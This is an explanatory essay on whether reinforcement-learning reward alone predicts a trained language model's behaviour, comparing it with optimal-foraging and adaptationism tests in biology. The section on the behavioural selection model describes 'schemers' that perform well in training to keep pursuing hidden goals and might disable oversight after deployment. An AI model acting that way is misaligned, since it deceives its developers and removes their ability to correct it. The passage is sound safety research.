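# Testing whether optimisation pressure dominates a trained model's behaviour

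## What it means for optimisation to dominate behaviour

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Optimisation pressure is the push this training exerts on the model. Many arguments about advanced AI assume optimisation dominance, the idea that a model trained hard enough on a reward does what the reward favours, whatever the model was like before. Researchers can test this assumption by holding a reward fixed, changing something else about the training and comparing how the resulting models behave.

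In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (November 2026) took a model that reads both images and text and gave it two tools, one that enlarges part of an image and one that runs Python code. They trained copies of the model to imitate different sets of worked examples. In the "Low" set each tool-using example called a tool once, and in the "High" set at least four times. Every copy then went through identical reinforcement learning, on the same questions in the same order, with a reward only for a correct final answer. Accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 59% to 67.67% for the Low copy and from 43% to 66.24% for the High copy, so their scores ended up close together. But the share of questions on which the Low copy used a tool rose from 68% to 75%, while the High copy's share fell from 51% to 5%, widening the gap in tool use from 17 points to 70.

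### How a model gets to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually comes late in a language model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Midtraining continues this on a smaller, more specialised mixture with more code, mathematics and instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and what follows. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Hu and colleagues made their copies differ at this stage.

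The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and a further 50 or 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning follow. For the larger model, the stages through long-document training took about 47 days and the later stages took about nine. The team also put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for those later stages.

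The starting model, meaning the model when reinforcement learning begins, already reflects a lot of earlier training. The probabilities it assigns to different behaviours are its prior. Optimisation dominance is the claim that reinforcement learning, a late and fairly short stretch of training, can override that prior.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A model's policy is the rule that gives each possible output a probability. In one step of reinforcement learning, the model answers a question several times by sampling from its policy, so the answers vary. A scorer then gives each answer a number, called the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the scorer is a program that checks the final answer and typically gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training compares each reward with the average for the group. According to *COPO* (2025), answers that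 score above the average become more likely and answers that score below it become less likely.

The common algorithm of this kind is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *SpeCal* (2026) calls widely used. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, it gives answer j an "advantage":

$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Hu and colleagues sampled five answers to each question. If two of the five are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each wrong one about −0.82. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights in proportion to these advantages, with a cap on how far one update can go. Hu and colleagues made 32 updates with 512 questions each, using about 82,000 sampled answers in total.

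This sort of training uses only answers that the model produced. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the group gives little or no signal. Credit also goes to the whole answer, so when a correct answer includes a tool call, the tool call becomes more likely whether or not it helped.

Many versions add a penalty for straying from the starting model, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, write the objective as expected reward minus this distance. Where the penalty applies, the objective depends on the starting model as well as the reward.

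The step also explains how one reward could push tool use in two directions. Hu and colleagues analyse an idealised version in which the share of attempts that use a tool, I, changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(1-I)(C-D)$$

where C is the success rate of attempts with a tool and D the success rate without. Tool use grows if C is larger and shrinks if D is. The High copy was bad at using its tools: after fine-tuning, access to them lowered its accuracy by 20 points, against 0.3 of a point for the Low copy. The reward therefore had a strong effect on tool use in the High copy, but somebody who knew only the reward could not have said which way it would push.

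Longer training does not necessarily fix this. The same equations imply that if training continues until every answer is correct, the final odds of using a tool equal the starting odds multiplied by the starting ratio C/D, so the result still depends on the starting model. In real networks, an update on one question also changes the answers to others, so the equation is a guide to the mechanism but can't be relied on for exact forecasts.

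### Stating the claim precisely

Optimisation dominance is the claim that the reward alone is enough to predict a trained model's behaviour, so other influences can be ignored.

The definition of "the reward" has to include the prompts used in training, because the same scoring rule can have different effects on different prompts. Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Olmo 3 model on random rewards, which favour nothing in particular. With 10,000 varied prompts, the model's scores collapsed on all three tests that they tracked. With only 100 mathematics prompts and the same scoring rule, its score on a mathematics test fell from 86% to about 32%, while a general-knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%.

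A claim that optimisation dominates behaviour has to specify which behaviour, how accurately it is measured, and a realistic range of starting models and set-ups. Dominance can hold for one behaviour and fail for another in the same models. The best evidence for dominance is in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), which reports runs from three starting models, each fine-tuned on answers from a different frontier model. All three reached comparable final performance, and the paper concludes that developers should attend more to the reinforcement learning than to the details of the starting model. That result is real, but it concerns performance on mathematics problems, which is exactly what the training rewarded. Hu and colleagues also found near-convergence on accuracy, and would have missed most of the differences between their models if they had measured only accuracy.

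Any influence on the outcome other than the reward is a non-selective factor. The starting model is one, and chance is another, because each run samples different answers. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes two reward objectives, each run three times with different random seeds, and a measure of how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The measure varied more between runs under the same objective than between the two objectives. Under the objective that rewarded accuracy, it ranged from −0.07 to +0.11, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. Three runs per objective is a small sample, but it suggests that comparing rewards using one run each is unreliable. Other non-selective factors include the network's architecture, which makes some rules easier to learn than others, and details of the algorithm, such as the size of its updates or when training stops.

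Optimisation pressure can be powerful without dominating a model's behaviour. Biologists have had the same argument about natural selection, and they distinguish the claims that selection played some part in a trait, that it played an important part, and that it is all one needs to know about to explain the trait. Saying that optimisation pressure dominates behaviour is a claim of the third kind.

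### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research set out a clear version of the alternative in their behavioural selection model, which concerns the motivations that training produces. They treat an AI as containing "cognitive patterns", pieces of internal computation that drive its actions, and ask which patterns lead to actions in training that make those patterns persist into the deployed model. Patterns persist mainly by leading to actions that score well.

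Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a follow-up, sorts the most successful patterns into three families. Fitness-seekers aim at reward, or at something close to it such as being deployed. Schemers have some other long-term goal and score well because that keeps them in a position to pursue it. Kludges are bundles of narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. All three do about equally well in training, so on this account the outcome depends on a set of "implicit priors" rather than on selection. Simplicity is one, because a single goal that applies everywhere may get reinforced in more situations than a narrow habit does. Another consideration counts against schemers, which need the extra reasoning that scoring well serves their real goal. That reasoning may weaken if training never exercises it.

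In this model, selection narrows the range of possible motivations, and non-selective factors determine which of those left the AI ends up with. Mallen has since stressed that this matters because motivations that produce the same behaviour in training can produce very different behaviour afterwards. For example, a schemer might use deployment to disable oversight, while a kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to carry out a kind of plan it never encountered in training.

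He also accepts several objections. The biggest is that the model omits reflection. An AI that deliberates about its own motivations may change them, and this could be the main cause of its final motivations. The model also omits the concrete ways a particular motivation might arise during training, and it barely covers change after deployment. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment, and the same might become true of AI systems with longer memories and more contact with each other.

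The argument that all the fittest patterns behave alike in training also assumes that there is a single best way to behave. The Low and High copies had almost the same score but very different habits, so the reward can leave behaviour open even in training, apart from any question about motives. The term "implicit priors" is also so broad that almost any result will fit it unless someone specifies beforehand which priors operate and how strongly.

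### What each view predicts

The dispute becomes testable once each side has to forecast an experiment.

| Test | If optimisation dominates | If non-selective factors matter |
|---|---|---|
| Train different starting models on the same reward | Their behaviour converges | Their behaviour stays apart, even where their scores meet |
| Repeat the training from one starting model | The runs agree | The runs scatter if chance matters, and agree if the starting model fixes the result |
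| Add more reinforcement learning | Traces of the starting model fade | The traces persist or grow |
| Compare the trained policy with a computed optimum | The policy matches it, apart from small random errors | The policy misses it in a consistent direction |

Besides the tool-use experiment, two smaller results bear on the first row. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) describes two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that were fine-tuned differently and then went through the same GRPO training. Their rewards converged, but one kept a higher entropy, meaning that it spread its probability over more possible next tokens. In *EASE-KV* (2026), a policy for allocating memory reached 75.5% accuracy from one starting point by choosing the action "0" 85% of the time, and 73.5% from another by choosing "−4" 81% of the time. Because these scores are two points apart, a defender of dominance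 could fairly say that the second policy had not finished learning.

That reply can be made whenever two models differ, which is why the third row is needed. The reply is good if the difference shrinks as training continues. In the tool-use experiment the difference grew, though the run was short, at 32 updates.

The second row describes low path dependence, which is weaker than dominance. Path dependence is the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, framed a related dispute around it. Runs may agree with one another because they share an architecture or a starting model, so agreement alone doesn't show that the reward determined their behaviour. The fourth row avoids this problem by comparing the policy with a separately computed best policy. This only works on tasks simple enough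 for somebody to compute the best policy, and it needs care when several policies tie for best (reward-equivalent policies).

One clear divergence between two models refutes dominance for the behaviour in question. Confirming dominance is far harder, as a commenter on the same post pointed out, because it requires showing that the models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

### Why the answer matters

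If optimisation pressure dominates a model's behaviour, we can predict that behaviour by working out what earns the most reward, and can ignore earlier training. A developer who wants an honest model has to ensure that honesty earns the most reward, because an honest disposition from an earlier stage of training will not survive if other behaviour earns more.

If optimisation pressure does not dominate, predicting a model's behaviour also requires knowing its training history. The post on path dependence describes the consequences. If early properties persist, a safety check halfway through training is still informative about the finished model, and a change made early may last. But two laboratories with slightly different procedures may get models with different dispositions, so one laboratory's reassuring result is weaker evidence about another's model.

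A model's answers may not show the relevant training history. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical small models on the same sequence of rewards. One model's rewards depended on its answers, and its twin received those same rewards whatever it answered. When both then learned a new task, the first model gained more in all eight pairs, by about four percentage points of expected reward on average. The advantage remained in a second experiment, which gave both twins the same answers to train on, fixed in advance. The study does not directly test dominance, because the twins had different rules linking answers to rewards, but it shows that training can leave effects in the weights that an ordinary evaluation, which scores answers at one moment, may not reveal.

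## How behavioural ecologists test optimal-foraging predictions

Behavioural ecologists study how an animal's behaviour affects its survival and reproduction. Many of them use optimal foraging theory, which assumes that natural selection has made animals about as good at getting food as they can be. They calculate what an animal should do if that is true, then compare this with what it does. In *Optimal Foraging Theory*, Pyke (2019) traces the approach to two papers from 1966. In the many tests since then, animals have fairly consistently changed their behaviour in the predicted direction, but often not by the predicted amount.

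### Options, currency and constraints

An optimality model has three parts. The options are what the animal can choose, such as how long to stay at a flower. The currency is the quantity the modeller assumes the animal maximises. The constraints are what the modeller treats as fixed, such as the distance between flowers or what the animal can know about them.

In reinforcement learning, the options are the model's possible outputs and the currency is the reward, which a developer writes. Biologists have to guess the currency. Natural selection favours fitness, an animal's contribution to the next generation, but Pyke points out how hard this is to measure. Researchers would have to make animals stay in feeding places for different lengths of time and then count their offspring. So biologists use a stand-in, most often the net rate of energy intake.

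Pyke thinks this stand-in is reasonable for a nectar-feeder that is doing little else and need not avoid predators, but much less so for an animal whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins. An animal that must survive a winter night without feeding may do best to minimise its chance of running short of energy, and a model that uses this currency can predict different behaviour.

### The marginal value theorem

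The best-known foraging model deals with food that comes in patches. Pyke's example is a hummingbird drinking nectar from flowers. The nectar comes more slowly as the bird drains a flower, but flying to a fresh one takes time. The marginal value theorem, published by the ecologist Eric Charnov in 1976, gives how long such a forager should stay in each patch.

Let g(t) be the energy gained after time t in a patch, and let T be the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, the forager repeats one cycle of travelling and feeding, so its long-run rate of gain is

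$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T+t}$$

To find the best stay, differentiate this and set the result to zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{g'(t)(T+t) - g(t)}{(T+t)^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{T+t^*}$$

The left side of the last equation is the forager's rate of gain at the moment it leaves. The right side is its average rate over the whole cycle, including travel, and this average is highest at t\*. So the forager should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the best average rate for the habitat, since the patch yields more than that average until then and less afterwards. If patches differ in quality, the forager should stay longer in the rich ones but leave every patch at the same rate of gain.

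Suppose g(t) = 12t/(t+4). The patch holds 12 units of energy, and the forager gets half of them in the first 4 units of time. The long-run rate is 12t/((t+4)(t+T)), and setting its derivative to zero gives t² = 4T, so the best stay is 2√T. With a travel time of 9, the forager should stay for 6 units of time. It collects 7.2 units of energy in a cycle of 15, a rate of 0.48. Its rate of gain on leaving is 48/(6+4)², which is also 0.48, as the theorem requires. With a travel time of 1, it should stay for 2 units of time, and its long-run rate is 1.33.

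So longer journeys should mean longer stays. Pyke also predicts that stays should get shorter as the habitat gets richer, but this depends on how the habitat improves. If every patch in the example held 24 units instead of 12, the best stay would still be 2√T, because the current rate and the average rate would both double. If food could be gathered faster from each patch, with the 4 in the formula replaced by 1, the best stay would halve. A stay in any one patch should also get shorter if only the other patches improve. An experimenter can therefore need to measure how the patches differ even to predict the direction of a change.

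The example also shows that a wrong choice can reduce a forager's intake rate only slightly. With a travel time of 9, a forager that stays for 9 units instead of 6 has an intake rate of 0.46 instead of 0.48, a loss of about 4%. A forager that leaves after 4 units has exactly the same rate as the one that stays for 9, more than twice as long.

### Dung flies

A classic quantitative test applies the theorem to mating. Male dung flies gather at fresh cowpats, where each male copulates with a female, guards her for a while and then leaves to search for another. The female corresponds to the patch. The longer a male copulates, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds fewer than the last.

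Sober's *Philosophy of Biology* (2000) describes how the biologist G. A. Parker measured each quantity in a model of copulation time in dung flies. Parker irradiated some males so that their sperm could still fertilise eggs but the eggs did not develop. When an irradiated male mated first and a normal male second, about 80% of the eggs developed. In the reverse order, about 20% did. The last male therefore fathers most of the offspring, which explains why males guard females after mating. Parker also found that fertilising all the eggs takes about 100 minutes of copulation, and that searching and guarding together take about 156.5 minutes. From these measurements he calculated that the best copulation time was 41 minutes, compared with an observed average of about 36.

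Sober admires this test because it could easily have failed. Reproduction easily explains why flies copulate, but it is much harder to explain why they do it for 36 minutes rather than five minutes or two hours, especially when the explanation has to use quantities measured separately.

Whether 36 minutes is close to 41 depends on how much the difference lowers a male's fertilisation rate, which can be estimated using a later paper. *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem* (Charnov and Parker, 1995) gives the share of eggs that the last male fertilises as 1 − e^(−ct), where t is copulation time and c is his rate of sperm transfer. Larger males transfer sperm faster and copulate for less time, so ct stays near 2.2 and the share near 89% whatever the male's size. For a male who copulates for 36 minutes, c is then about 0.061 per minute. With 156.5 minutes of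 searching and guarding, his fertilisation rate would be highest if he copulated for about 42 minutes. Stopping at 36 lowers that rate by less than 1%, and stopping anywhere from 28 to 65 minutes lowers it by less than 5%.

The flies therefore do almost as well as they could under the model. But the flat curve makes it harder to attribute the near-match in minutes to selection alone. Although a 1% advantage can matter over many generations, some other influence could change the flies' times by several minutes with little effect on how well they do.

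Sober raises two further problems. Parker took the time for searching and guarding as given, as though copulation time had evolved last. If all three evolved together, several combinations might be equally good, and selection would not explain which one the flies ended up with. Parker also reported averages without showing how much individual males varied. The theory's prediction applies to each male, and a population can have the right average even if few of its members behave optimally.

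### Great tits choosing prey

Similar reasoning predicts what a forager should eat. Suppose it meets prey one at a time. A good item gives energy E₁ and takes time h₁ to handle, and a poor item gives E₂ and takes h₂. If the forager eats only good prey and meets λ of them per unit of searching time, its rate of gain is

$$\frac{\lambda E_1}{1+\lambda h_1}$$

A forager should take a poor item only if its energy per second of handling, E₂/h₂, is higher than the rate the forager would get from eating only good prey. Suppose a good item gives 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to handle, while a poor one gives 4 units and takes 4 seconds, or 1 unit per second. If the forager finds a good item in less than 5 seconds of searching on average, eating only good prey yields more than 1 unit per second, and it should ignore poor prey completely.

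The model makes two predictions that are not obvious. First, the abundance of poor prey should not affect whether the animal eats them, because that abundance does not appear in the condition. Second, the animal should switch abruptly from always taking poor prey to never taking them.

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit*, tested this by sending pieces of mealworm, some more profitable than others, past five captive birds on a moving belt, one bird at a time. When both kinds were scarce, the birds were not selective. When good prey became common, they ignored the poor kind, however common it was. This fits the first prediction well, but the second failed because the birds did not switch in a single step. The team suggested the birds were spending time sampling to find out what was available.

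The success may have depended partly on the set-up. In some earlier tests, a bird could predict its next prey item. In *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?* (2003), Berec, Krivan and Berec prevented this by running a similar experiment with the prey in random order, at four encounter rates. The birds took the better prey in 95% of cases, but in 77% of cases their consumption of the poorer prey was statistically indistinguishable from always attacking it. This does not prove that they attacked it every time, but they were much less selective than the 1977 result suggested.

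### Pooling the tests

It is easy to pick single experiments like these to support either side. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, collected quantitative tests of the theorem across birds, mammals, fish and insects. In 26 studies he could compare how long the animals stayed in a patch with the predicted optimum, and in 23 the two differed. The animals usually stayed too long in 19 of those, usually left too early in two, and erred in both directions about equally in the other two. Another seven studies contradicted the theorem without showing whether the animals stayed too long or left too early.

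| Animal | Set-up | Result against the predicted optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Starlings | Equal patches, varying travel times | 11 of 12 birds matched it |
| Guinea pigs | Two patches, one better than the other | Matched it in 12 trials, stayed too long in 6 |
| Bluegill sunfish | Four equal patches, visited in sequence | Stayed 4% to 157% too long on average |
| Blue jays | Patches with one prey item or none | Stayed too long in empty patches, and more so if fed beforehand |
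| Great tits | Rich and poor patches | Left rich patches too early and poor ones too late |
| Dung flies | Each female counts as a patch | Stopped copulating 14% too early |

If animals were equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least as lopsided as 19 to 2 would occur about twice in 10,000 tries. That calculation favours the result by treating the studies as independent, when several used the same species. Nonacs also accepted each study's calculations as reported, and in most studies individual animals varied a lot. Even so, the pattern is too strong to attribute to sloppy measurement.

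*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports the same bias in a more recent experiment. In simulations, the best stay was 89 seconds when travel was short and 147 seconds when it was long. The rats overstayed in every condition, but their first visits in a session were near or below the optimum, and later visits grew longer until some were nearly double it. Inexperience is therefore a poor explanation, because the rats were further from the optimum at the end of a session than near the start. Waning hunger might explain the longer stays, since the blue jays also stayed longer after eating.

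### The right direction and the right number

A model fits qualitatively if behaviour changes in the predicted direction, and quantitatively if behaviour matches the predicted number. Pyke judges that foraging theory has done reasonably well qualitatively and less well quantitatively. In an earlier review, *Optimal foraging* (1977), Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov found the simple models reasonably well supported but expected them to need a lot of modification.

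Qualitative fit is weak evidence that an animal is maximising anything in particular, because many other rules predict changes in the same direction. *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2026) lists simple rules that other researchers have proposed, such as leaving after a fixed number of items or after a certain time without finding food. In a starling experiment described in Nonacs's survey, the birds stayed longer after a long journey than after a short one, although according to the marginal value theorem the best stay depends only on the average journey. A bird that reacts to its last journey will also stay longer in habitats where journeys are generally long, so an experimenter who only compared a long-journey habitat with a short-journey one would have counted the result as support for the theorem.

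Large samples can also make a weak trend look like strong support. *Social resource foraging is guided by the principles of the Marginal Value Theorem* reports that, across 3,187 decisions in one of its two settings, monkeys stayed longer in a patch when the next one was further away. The result is highly significant, but the correlation is only 0.069 on a scale from −1 to 1. If two decisions that differ in both travel time and length of stay are picked at random, the one with the longer journey has the longer stay about 53% of the time. Travel time therefore explains very little of when a given monkey left.

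Ecologists also can't assume that the predicted directions of effects will hold once they make the model more realistic. Nonacs simulated foragers that had to avoid predators as well as find food. When travel between patches became more demanding, the foragers that maximised survival left slightly more food in the richest patches, whereas the marginal value theorem predicts that they would leave less.

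### Why animals might stay too long

Nonacs argues that a consistent bias means the model omits something fundamental, since imprecision alone would produce errors in both directions. His main candidates are predators and the animal's own condition. In his simulation, predators lie in wait in some of the patches. The longer a forager has fed without meeting one, the safer its patch probably is, while every move carries a 5% risk of death. The forager that survives best stays longer than the theorem predicts and carries 15% to 25% less energy in reserve than one that follows the theorem.

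This explanation changes the currency from energy to survival, which seems reasonable for wild animals. It seems less reasonable for a laboratory pigeon, unless the pigeon is using habits that evolved in a more dangerous place. In that case its behaviour reflects its evolutionary history as well as its present rewards.

But imprecision can cause a one-sided bias if errors in one direction reduce the rate of gain more than errors in the other. In the worked example with a travel time of 9, leaving 3 units too early reduces the rate of gain by 11%, while leaving 3 units too late reduces it by only 4%. Suppose a forager always misses its intended leaving time by 3 units, half the time early and half the time late. Its best target is then about 7.4 units instead of 6. An animal with poor timing could therefore overstay on average while maximising its energy as well as it can. The model's currency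 would be right, but its constraints would wrongly assume perfect timing.

Both accounts predict overstaying, so finding more examples of it will not show which is right. To distinguish them, an experimenter could vary the danger of travelling while keeping the food constant, or measure how precisely the animals time their visits.

### Whether a failed model can always be rescued

The theory's best-known critics object to this freedom to revise the model. In *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time* (1987), Pierce and Ollason argue that nobody can know in advance what a piece of behaviour is for. If an animal does not maximise energy, a biologist can say that it was maximising something else, or that it perceives its surroundings differently. With enough freedom, a biologist can always find some function that the behaviour maximises. They compare the result to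 old Earth-centred models of the solar system, which astronomers made very accurate by adding small circles to the planets' orbits, even though the planets do not go round the Earth.

In a 1977 experiment by R. J. Cowie, great tits in an aviary stayed in food patches longer than predicted. Cowie then allowed for a difference in energy use between searching and travelling, which he had previously treated as negligible, and the discrepancy was no longer statistically significant. Pierce and Ollason object that he should have measured energy use in the birds. Pyke counts the experiment as a quantitative success, while Nonacs lists it as a case of overstaying, so the theory's record depends partly on whether one judges the original model or the revised one.

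Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987), in *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*, replied that most of Pierce and Ollason's attack misunderstands how optimality models work. They argue that "fitness" has a definite technical meaning in any particular model, though it may sound circular in casual talk, and that modellers have a more sophisticated view of constraints than the critics allow. Pierce and Ollason had listed their objections in decreasing order of importance, and the later ones concern the evidence, including poorly designed tests and failed predictions. Stearns and Schmid-Hempel accept some of these later points, especially about problems in analysing foraging behaviour. They therefore defend the logic of the method much more firmly than its results up to then.

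*Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models* (Dunning, 1988) supports some of those practical complaints. Dunning looked at tests of patch-choice models and found that nearly every assumption he examined failed in at least some of the studies. If an experiment breaks a model's assumptions, its results are weak evidence about the model, whether or not they match the predictions.

Pyke defends revising a model after it fails as normal science, and argues that reasonable revisions have generally brought predictions much closer to observations. Nonacs and Dill respond to a proposal that animals "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. They argue that optimal foraging produces several rival hypotheses that researchers can test against each other, whereas satisficing is either trivial or a special case of optimal foraging.

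Pyke is right that abandoning a model at its first failure would be silly, but better agreement after a revision is weak evidence if the modeller chose the revision to produce it. A revision is better supported when somebody measures the new factor separately, or when the revised model correctly predicts something new. Nonacs describes a good example from B. D. Roitberg, who modelled fruit flies that search trees for fruit to lay eggs in and misjudge how quickly they will find the next tree. Small errors hardly mattered, but when the errors were large, pessimistic flies did worse than optimistic ones. Roitberg therefore predicted that optimistic flies would be more common in nature, and observations confirmed this.

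Another way to limit the freedom is to penalise its use. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* compares two versions of the theorem. One uses the true travel times and the true rate at which patches run down. The other allows the animal to have mistaken beliefs about both, and estimates those beliefs from its behaviour. Without limits, such beliefs could explain away many departures from the theorem, so the fitting procedure penalises them more the further they are from the true values. The penalty favours small mistakes over large ones, but it does not show that the animal holds the estimated beliefs.

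Pierce and Ollason note that John Maynard Smith, a leading user of optimality models, accepted that tests of these models assume optimality and examine a particular idea about what the behaviour is for. A biologist who tries several currencies until one fits may therefore learn a lot about the animal without testing whether it is optimal. Optimisation dominance is a claim about a reward that somebody has already specified, so the comparable evidence is how well the original currency predicted behaviour. Most of the tests that Nonacs collected fail by that standard.

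Researchers who test a trained model can avoid part of this problem because they know the reward and cannot change it after seeing the result. They can still revise the constraints, for example by saying that the network was too small or the training too short. Cowie's experiment suggests measuring such a limit directly before using it to explain a failed prediction.

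## Testing whether selection alone explains a trait

A trait can match a calculated optimum, as copulation time in Parker's dung flies nearly does, even if natural selection was not its only important cause. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) propose a way to test the stronger claim that selection alone is enough to explain a trait. They define adaptationism as the view that this is true of most traits above the molecular level.

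### Three grades of claim

Orzack and Sober distinguish three claims about a trait, each stronger than the one before:

- U, for "ubiquitous": selection played some role in the trait's evolution.
- I, for "important": selection was an important cause of it.
- O, for "optimal": selection is a sufficient explanation of it, and the trait is locally optimal.

Selection is an important cause of a trait if ignoring it makes predictions worse. It is a sufficient explanation if adding other influences would not significantly improve the predictions. A trait is locally optimal if it does at least as well as the alternatives realistically available to that population. Elephants would escape predators more easily if they could fly, but flight is not a realistic alternative for them, so the way they run can still be locally optimal.

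A simple genetic case shows how the grades differ. Suppose a common gene variant raises its carriers' fitness by 0.1%. Selection competes with genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies because some individuals happen to leave more offspring. Their relative strength depends on 2Ns, where N is roughly the number of breeding individuals and s is the variant's advantage. In a population of 50, 2Ns is 0.1 and drift is much stronger than selection, so U is true but I is false. In a population of 500, 2Ns is 1 and both selection and drift matter, so I is true but O is false. In a population of 50,000, 2Ns is 100 and a biologist can usually ignore drift.

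Genetics can also rule out O in a large population. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have an advantage where malaria is common, but when two of them have children, only half the children on average inherit exactly one copy. Selection strongly affects how common the gene is, yet it can't give everyone the best combination of gene copies.

### The two-part test

Orzack and Sober call an optimality model "censored" because it leaves out every evolutionary force except selection. An uncensored model adds other influences, such as drift or the way genes determine the trait. If O is true, the uncensored model should not predict the trait significantly better than the censored one.

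The censored model must first be quantitatively accurate. For example, its predicted value should fall within the 95% confidence interval around the observed average. Orzack and Sober want researchers to choose the criterion before they look at the fit, because people who judge fit by eye can reach very different conclusions. Two biologists wrote that one set of wasp data met the predictions with "incredible precision", while another saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

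The model must also fit every individual equally well. Orzack and Sober require this because selection should have removed inferior variants of any trait that matters much to fitness. If individuals still differ, something other than selection may have affected the trait. Researchers therefore have to measure each individual several times to distinguish real differences from measurement error.

Digger wasps illustrate why matching a population's average behaviour is not enough to show that selection alone explains a trait. A female either digs her own nest or enters another female's, and an optimality model predicts a mix of the two. Suppose it predicts 60% digging. A population in which 60% of females always dig and 40% always enter would match this prediction, but no female would follow the mix herself, and something other than selection could determine which females dig. Orzack and Sober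 therefore accept O only if each female makes both choices in the predicted proportions. A population in New Hampshire passed this test, since its overall mix did not differ significantly from the prediction and its females did not differ significantly from one another. A population in Michigan did not fit the model.

The New Hampshire result is weaker than it looks, because a female makes this choice only about a dozen times in her life. If her true rate of digging is 60%, her observed rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so moderate differences between females would be hard to detect. Orzack and Sober warn that small samples make O too easy to accept.

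The strongest claim that each result can support is as follows.

| Fit of the censored model | Individuals fit equally well | Individuals differ in fit | Only averages known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right number | O | I | I |
| Right direction, wrong number | I | I | I |
| Wrong direction | U | U | U |

### Sex ratios in parasitic wasps

The wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs on other insects, and its offspring often mate with one another before the daughters leave. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what sex ratio a mother should produce in these conditions. Suppose n females lay equal numbers of eggs in the same place. One makes a fraction x of her offspring sons, and the others each make a fraction y. Her success is then proportional to

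$$W = (1-x) + \frac{x}{x+(n-1)y}\,\big[(1-x)+(n-1)(1-y)\big]$$

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts all the daughters, hers and other females', that her sons fertilise. At the stable ratio no female can gain by changing x, so we set the derivative of W to zero and then put x = y, which gives

$$x^* = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

A lone female should produce hardly any sons, because they would only compete with one another to mate with their sisters. Females in a group of two should each produce 25% sons, and those in a group of five 40%, with the figure approaching half in large groups. The way wasps inherit their genes lowers some of these figures slightly.

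Orzack and his colleagues tested predictions of this kind on 12 strains from one population. Each strain descended from a single female, so measuring many of its members was like measuring one individual repeatedly. They recorded the sex ratios that females produced when laying alone, on a host that another female had already used, and alongside different numbers of females. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but none of the models was quantitatively accurate, and the strains differed significantly in how well they fitted the models. Orzack and Sober conclude that I is true of these traits and that the evidence does not support O. They think it likely, though unproven, that genetics prevented selection from producing the optimum.

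This result depends partly on the choice of statistic. The simple model predicts no sons for a lone female, but real ones almost always produce a few. A standard goodness-of-fit test divides by the expected number of sons, which is zero, so a single son makes the misfit infinite. For females laying in groups, the researchers instead measured how closely the order of the observed sex ratios matched the predicted order, on a scale where 1 is perfect. No strain's confidence interval reached 0.95. Ordinary scatter between broods also lowers this measure, so the differences between strains are probably better evidence against O.

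Researchers can use an uncensored model to suggest what interfered. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, describes a model that Orzack proposed after an earlier experiment on the same species. A female who lays second on a host should produce more sons if the first brood is large, because her sons can then mate with another female's daughters. Orzack found that the optimality model fitted these second broods poorly. He suggested that the second female detects a chemical signal from the first and responds, imprecisely, by producing more sons, and that she may miss the signal if the first brood is small. This would explain both the scatter and the direction of some errors, but it still needed testing.

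Tests that meet both requirements are rare. Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only the work on the digger wasp and *Nasonia* suitable. They hoped biologists would run 40 or 50 more tests, and thought 45 successes out of 50 would be enough to accept adaptationism.

### Objections to the test

Brandon and Rausher (1996), in *Testing adaptationism*, objected to any use of optimality models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, they treat local optimality and the importance of selection as separate claims. Orzack and Sober partly agree, since they accept that selection can act alone without producing an optimum. *Adaptationism, Optimality Models, and Tests of Adaptive Scenarios* (2001) names two common situations in which this can happen: when a trait's success depends on what the rest of the population does, and when the environment varies.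 So selection may still be the only important cause of a trait that fails the test. The objection is weaker against a positive result, which supports both halves of O.

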